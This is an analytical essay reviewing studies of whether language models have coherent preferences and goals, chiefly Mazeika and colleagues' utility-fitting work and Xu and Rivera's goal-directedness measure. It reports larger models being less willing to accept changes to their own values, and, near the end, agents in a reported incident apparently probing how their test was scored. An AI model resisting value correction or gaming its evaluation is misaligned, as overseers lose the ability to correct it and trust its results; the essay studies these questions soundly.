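A model could make erratic mistakes and still have stable preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in *Utility Engineering* by giving models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and telling them to name the one they would prefer, answering only A or B. They asked each question several times and in both orders, in case a model tended to pick whichever option came first. They tested 23 models, using 500 outcomes.

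They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Because a model's answers can vary, they gave each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The model's probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the size of the gap into a probability. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1, property rights for AIs a mean of 0, and both a variance of 0.5. The expression in brackets is then 1, and the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If no set of means and variances predicts the answers well, the model's preferences don't form a ranking.

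A utility function fit the preferences of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circular preference in a quarter of all groups of three options, compared with less than 1% for the largest models. The value that larger models gave to a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average value of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict a model's preferences from its internal activity, and did so more accurately for larger models.

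The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in more than 60% of cases. This connects the ranking to the models' free answers, though in up to 40% of cases they named something else.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. This seems to support the prediction, usually based on coherence arguments, that capable systems turn into consistent maximisers. But the models had nothing at stake, and nobody was exploiting their inconsistencies. Perhaps they learned a consistent ranking from the human writing they were trained on, in which people mostly agree that a gift is better than an earthquake. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that shared training data explains why larger models' preferences resemble one another.

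### What forced choices can miss

The method makes consistency easier to find because a model that may answer only A or B can't say that two outcomes are incomparable. The woman who had no preference between a freer country and a richer one would have had to pick one. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but the instructions had already prevented the model from giving the most direct evidence against completeness.

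The 500 outcomes also vary widely, which makes circular preferences rarer. The circular preferences that Tversky reported depended on cards that differed only slightly. Three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list will seldom be so similar, so a model that would show circular preferences with Tversky's cards could still show almost none in this test.

Averaging repeated answers hides some inconsistency too. When Mazeika and colleagues tested how well a utility function predicted a model's choices, they counted a 60% preference the same as a 100% one. The function could then predict every preference correctly even if individual answers went the other way 40% of the time. Hägele and colleagues studied the variation that averaging removes, so the two sets of results conflict much less than they appear to. Claude Sonnet 4 might switch between two answers about being disconnected and still,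 on average, slightly prefer one.

A model can also express different preferences depending on how it is questioned. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny this preference when asked directly. They consider the calculated preference its implicit value and the denial superficial. One could equally say that the model answers inconsistently, and that its forced choices are only one set of its answers.

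### Trade-offs and time

To calculate such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different amounts of each good and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the amount and a and b are numbers for that good. This curve often fitted very well. It means that going from 10 units to 20 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200. Extra units therefore lose value, as they did for the agent that divided its 100 units evenly, which suggests something unlike monomania. The curve never levels off, however, so a model with these preferences would always want more, and Mazeika and colleagues compared amounts of one good with amounts of another without offering mixtures of the two.

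Mazeika and colleagues report two other results relevant to Bostrom's prediction that agents will seek power and protect their goals. Larger models chose against outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, but they were also less likely to accept large changes to their own values. Mazeika and colleagues add that the second result doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

To measure patience, the researchers offered the models $1,000 immediately or a different sum after a delay of between one month and five years. They varied the delayed sum to find the amount at which a model was indifferent. For example, a model that considers $2,000 in a year as good as $1,000 now values money a year away half as much as money now. As models grew, a hyperbola fitted their answers better, and the constant discount factor used in reinforcement learning fitted them worse. The main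 analysis left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve.

Mazeika and colleagues infer from the hyperbolic shape of larger models' discount curves that these models place considerable weight on the future. A hyperbola does fall more slowly at long delays than a curve with a constant discount factor. If money keeps half its weight after one year on both curves, it keeps 17% after five years on the hyperbola and only 3% on the other. But hyperbolas can be steep or shallow, like those of the poor and the better forecaster, so a hyperbolic shape alone doesn't show how patient a model is, let alone that larger models are more patient.

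Hyperbolic discounting also leads to changes of mind like the poor forecaster's, and people's choices roughly fit it. In this respect the larger models became more like people and less like an agent that keeps to its plans. They may simply have learned from human writing how people usually answer such questions.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A twitching robot can have perfectly consistent preferences, so we also need to measure whether a system pursues a goal at all. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has goals to the extent that describing it as having them explains its behaviour well. The paper measures how much more likely a pattern of behaviour would be if it were chosen to serve a goal than if it were chosen at random.

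In one test, an agent moves among 10 places and can take any of 4 actions in each. A policy specifies one action for every place, so there are 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million. If someone picks a policy at random, each has about a one-in-a-million chance. Someone could instead give the places random rewards and then pick a policy that does nearly as well as possible. Policies that are useful for many different rewards come up more often this way. If a policy's chance rises to 20 in a million under the second method, its goal-directedness is 20, the ratio of the two chances. Anyone who saw this policy, and thought beforehand that the two methods were equally likely, should now be about 95% confident that it serves a goal.

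These chances can rarely be calculated exactly, so Xu and Rivera trained a program to estimate them from examples. They generated 10,000 small environments and paired half with good policies and the rest with random ones. The most useful clue was whether a policy made the agent stay where it was. Policies that served a goal did this less often and tended to lead the agent to places from which it could reach many others.

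Xu and Rivera also used rewards in only a few places, which comes closer to testing for monomania. An agent that values a single place has nothing to weigh against it, unlike an agent that values something in every place. But they chose such rewards because an agent that can earn a reward only in a distant place has to plan several steps ahead.

The method is much less convincing for language models. Xu and Rivera trained one version of Llama 2 on every word of the solutions to mathematical problems, and another on a single random word in each solution. Their program learned to distinguish the two versions by their internal activity, and could still do so on a different set of problems. But learning from one word in each solution doesn't give a model a narrower goal, so the program may have detected how the models were trained rather than what they pursue.

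Researchers also can't check the results independently, because they don't agree on which systems are goal-directed. The measure depends on which goals are considered likely. Every policy is optimal for some reward, including the robot's twitching, so someone who thought rewards for twitching were common would have to give the robot a high score.

### Errors, preferences and persistent action

Hägele and colleagues measure whether a model's mistakes are consistent, and Mazeika and colleagues measure whether its stated preferences are. Neither kind of consistency is enough to show that a model pursues a goal. A calculator with a faulty key makes the same mistake every time without wanting anything, and a person can rank mountains in a consistent order without intending to climb any of them.

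People who fear single-minded machines mostly worry about persistence, which means continuing to work towards the same result as circumstances change. A burglar who tries a different window every night is persistent, even though his failures have little in common and he might describe his goals inconsistently. METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents involved in a security incident that July seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored. This is some evidence that AI agents can persistently pursue a score.

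Persistence alone does not show monomania. A mother searching for a lost child may be as persistent as a monomaniac, and the difference appears only when the search would harm something else she cares about. To measure monomania, researchers would have to let a system keep getting more of what it seemed to pursue, while doing increasing harm to other things, and see whether it ever stopped. The exchange rates of Mazeika and colleagues are a step towards this, but they come from models' stated preferences. A test of monomania would have to examine what a system does over many steps, when it has some reason to expect that its choices will have real effects.
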